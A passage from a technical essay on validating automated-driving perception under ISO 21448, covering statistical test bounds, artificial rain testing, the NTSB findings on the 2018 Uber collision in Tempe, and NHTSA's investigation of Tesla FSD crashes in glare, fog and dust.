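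They also avoid assuming that successive frames are independent. They calculate the upper limit on the risk as if the detector had only one chance to see each object. This makes the requirement stricter than necessary if the errors vary from frame to frame, but the requirement remains valid if the detector misses an object in every frame.

The frequency of the condition is also uncertain. If engineers find ten encounters in 10,000 hours of recordings, their best estimate is one per 1,000 hours, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.84 per 1,000 hours. To use this higher figure and have 95% confidence in the overall result, they have to show a failure rate of at most about 0.54% per encounter, which takes 677 encounters without a failure instead of 299.

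If ten equally common conditions share the permitted rate, the tolerable failure rate per encounter falls to 0.1%. Engineers then need 2,995 encounters without a failure for each condition, or nearly 30,000 in total. That is a hundred times as many as they would need for a single condition with the whole permitted rate to itself. They can test all ten conditions during the same ordinary road driving.

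Rarer conditions need less evidence under this calculation. A condition that a car meets once in 100,000 hours could cause a failure every time it occurred without exceeding the permitted rate. Engineers still couldn't ignore the condition, because ISO 21448 also requires that no known scenario expose particular road users to unreasonable risk.

Staged encounters count as evidence only if they resemble real ones, and realistic rain is hard to produce. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from CARISSMA, a German test facility. When its operators set the artificial rain to 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour, the average intensity was about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. If a lidar passed 299 tests at the highest setting, the results would therefore be evidence of how it performs at about 31 millimetres per hour rather than the nominal 50.

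The intensity also varies within a test area. Xia and colleagues took measurements at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. The simulated rain along two paths they recommend for testing was equivalent to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour of real rain. Matching the intensity of real rain isn't enough, because the size and speed of the drops also affect the laser light. In one earlier experiment they describe, the lidar received fewer points from a target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at the highest setting, probably because the operators had changed the nozzles.

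Betschinske and colleagues report that simulation can't yet replace road tests because its models of sensors and their surroundings aren't accurate enough. Engineers also have to choose which values to simulate, and a car's behaviour doesn't always change smoothly between them, so a car that copes with 20 and 30 millimetres of rain per hour may not cope with 25.

Repeating one staged scene 299 times would not satisfy the zero-failure bound either, because tests with the same car at the same distance under the same nozzles are as dependent as the frames of a single recording. Engineers have to vary the vehicles, distances, lighting and rain in the proportions drivers encounter, which requires recordings of real rain.

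## Two road cases: the Tempe collision and Tesla's driving software in poor visibility

Cars on public roads also meet conditions that engineers have not staged in tests. When someone dies, investigators may publish what the car's software recorded, and outsiders can then trace the failure step by step. US agencies have published detailed documents on a fatal collision in Tempe in 2018 and on a series of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust.

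### The collision in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental driving system, which used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists what the system recorded.

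The road was dry and had street lighting. The woman was crossing about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
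| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on the object's class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary.

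Whenever the classification changed, the system also discarded the object's earlier positions, which were the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in emergencies that required very hard braking. This delay gave the system time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

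After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

The one-second delay was not the only obstacle to effective braking. The recorded speeds put the SUV about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency, travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had immediately braked at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², its speed at impact would have been:

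√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With this limit, the SUV would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, even without the delay. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph in the same calculation.

### Sorting the causes

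NTSB does not use the terms of ISO 21448, so the following table is an interpretation of its findings.

| Part of the model | In the Tempe collision |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A person pushes a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk |
| Insufficiency of specification | The design gives pedestrians outside crosswalks no goal of crossing, discards earlier positions after a change of class, and does not allow hard braking just to soften an impact |
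| Performance insufficiency | The system cannot settle on a class for the person |
| Hazardous behaviour | The SUV continues towards the person at about 44 mph |
| Loss of control | The operator is looking down, and the Volvo's own emergency braking is off |

The two insufficiencies are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because the NTSB explains the misclassification in two ways. In describing the crash, the NTSB attributes the error to a design that did not consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which would be an insufficiency of specification. In its later analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians but that identifying objects is difficult for any such system, which points to a performance insufficiency.

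The second explanation fits the rest of the design better. If the system had kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could have used that person's speed and direction to predict a crossing, even without a crosswalk. A stable, correct classification might therefore have been enough to predict the woman's path.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep objects' earlier positions, consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and brake without the delay. It then simulated the collision with a version from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid a collision. But the simulation doesn't show which change was necessary, because the new version differed in several ways.

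One crash also can't show which parts of the triggering condition mattered. The forward camera's video shows the woman only about two seconds before impact, so darkness may have made her harder to classify. But the radar and lidar, which don't need daylight, had already detected her. The bicycle may have confused the system more than the dark did. To estimate how often drivers meet this condition, engineers need to know whether to count crossings in daylight, or those by people without bicycles. To find out, they would have to vary one feature at a time, as SEDE's third search does with simulated faces.

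The operator was supposed to correct the effects of the misclassification, which she could not have caused. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, for five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

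Uber had also removed other safeguards. In autumn 2017, it stopped putting a second person in each test vehicle. It also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

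The NTSB did not establish that a neural network's output caused the crash. It mentions machine learning as a general feature of developing such systems, but doesn't say what type of algorithm Uber's system used to classify objects. Even if the algorithm was a DNN, its unstable classifications led to a collision only in combination with the rules for predicting paths and braking, and might have done no harm with better rules.

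### What the collision added to the analysis

Uber already knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. The scenario was therefore known in the sense of ISO 21448, but the software's design did not account for it.

The effect of the changing classifications is harder to foresee. A list of road conditions would not include "an object whose class keeps changing", because the changes depend on how the software responds to the road. Classifying a person with a bicycle as a bicycle looks like a minor error in any single frame. The danger came from the repeated changes of class, which makes this an error sequence in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's sense.

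The crash also shows how a weakness in the software can combine with human behaviour. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. NTSB cites research on automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. In a risk calculation, controllability therefore depends partly on how reliable the system is. If engineers halve the rate of hazardous behaviour, they can't assume operators will still catch the same share of the remaining failures.

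We can't calculate a failure rate from the collision. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but nobody published how often it encountered someone crossing outside a crosswalk. If this happened once in 100 trips, there were 500 encounters, and one fatal collision gives a failure rate of 0.2%. The rate rises to 2% if it happened once in 1,000 trips, since there were then only 50 encounters.

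At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists near the site in one day, but a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers. The count also does not show how many crossed in front of a car. Even the number of such crossings would not show how often the software failed, because an operator could have prevented a collision by braking in time.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

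Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras and has no radar or lidar to detect a vehicle that the cameras miss. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes after cars using FSD entered areas of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four such crashes, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a car killed a pedestrian, which happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Green Car Reports' *The NHTSA is looking at the safety of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system*.

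In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes this as a required step before a possible recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the investigation's new scope.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9, plus 6 that may be related |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
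| Estimated number of vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged problem | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The system does not detect that its performance has degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

The number of vehicles is the number equipped with FSD, not the number that have had a problem. The change in the alleged problem matters more. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, it added a degradation detection system that was supposed to recognise when the cameras could not see well enough. In glare, the software may therefore miss the vehicle ahead and also fail to notice that it can't see properly. If it recognised poor visibility early enough, an attentive driver could often make up for its failure to detect the vehicle.

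In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it.

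Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold information that the company had marked as confidential in its data on 22 reported incidents. Tesla made the same request for eight more incidents in March 2026.

### What NHTSA wants to know

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests about its driving software in a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asks which visibility conditions the software can and can't recognise, and how the software decides whether to keep driving. For each condition that makes the software hand over control, NHTSA wants to know how long it takes to recognise the problem, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks for the greatest distance at which the software can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. With these figures, engineers could replace a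 vague condition such as "poor visibility" with a measurable limit, such as the fog density at which the detection range becomes shorter than the stopping distance.

NHTSA also requested data on two versions of the software that detects degraded vision. It wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test each version, and how often each was right or wrong. From these counts, the agency could calculate the share of degraded scenes that each version missed in Tesla's tests. That failure rate would apply to the road only if the test scenes resembled what drivers encounter.

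In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla about attempts to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. A detector that warns less often may annoy drivers less but miss more real dangers, so NHTSA asks Tesla to describe any such trade-offs. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to see any tests of how these changes affected drivers' ability to respond.

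Several of NHTSA's requests to Tesla concern what drivers believe. The agency writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions impaired FSD or that they themselves were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla whether certain public statements are accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned Tesla about statements that an update would reduce the need for driver attention.

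Glare can also reduce controllability, because a low sun ahead can dazzle the driver as well as the camera. A driver who takes over at that moment may not see the vehicle ahead either. Engineers therefore can't use measurements of driver takeover in clear weather to judge controllability in glare.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one for crash data (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

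The same article reports that a Tesla struck a parked police car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so the crash can't yet be used as evidence about either.

### Nine crashes without a denominator

NHTSA has not established that a neural network's output caused any of the nine crashes. It refers to an "alleged defect" and says that the data raise concerns. Under NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a crash counts if FSD was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. In the 2026 letter, the window is 15 seconds. A crash can therefore count even if the driver had already taken over. When FSD did miss a vehicle ahead, the cause could be a network that misread a usable image, the tracking software, or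 a camera that recorded almost nothing but glare. Engineers would need the recordings from each crash to determine which it was.

Measuring how dangerous FSD is in poor visibility requires knowing the distance driven in those conditions, including on drives without a crash. The nine crashes alone are not enough, even if FSD caused all of them. Both information requests cover mileage by driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not by visibility.

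Suppose, using invented figures, that cars using FSD covered a billion miles during the period of the nine crashes. If 1% of that distance was in glare, fog or dust, there was one crash per 1.1 million miles in those conditions, and if 5% was, there was one per 5.6 million. Chance adds more uncertainty, since a count of nine is compatible with a true average of about 4 to 17. Engineers would also need FSD's crash rate in clear conditions to decide whether poor visibility makes it more dangerous, and human drivers' crash rate in the same poor conditions to compare FSD with them.

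The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify all relevant crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office added in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be among those not reported.

Tesla could estimate some of the missing mileage. It could use the time and a car's location and direction of travel to work out when the car was driving towards a low sun, though not whether clouds or buildings blocked the sun. Weather stations record fog, but a dust cloud on one stretch of road may appear only in the camera images. The degradation detector's own log would undercount the hours driven in these conditions, just as a driver-monitoring camera's log undercounts the faces it misreads.

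A crash rate in poor visibility would still understate the software's failure rate, because drivers may brake in time after most failures. Nine crashes imply about 90 dangerous failures if drivers catch 90% of them, and about 900 if they catch 99%. Tesla could narrow this range by using the field monitoring that ISO 21448 requires to count the drives through glare or fog in which the driver took over or the software briefly lost track of the vehicle ahead.
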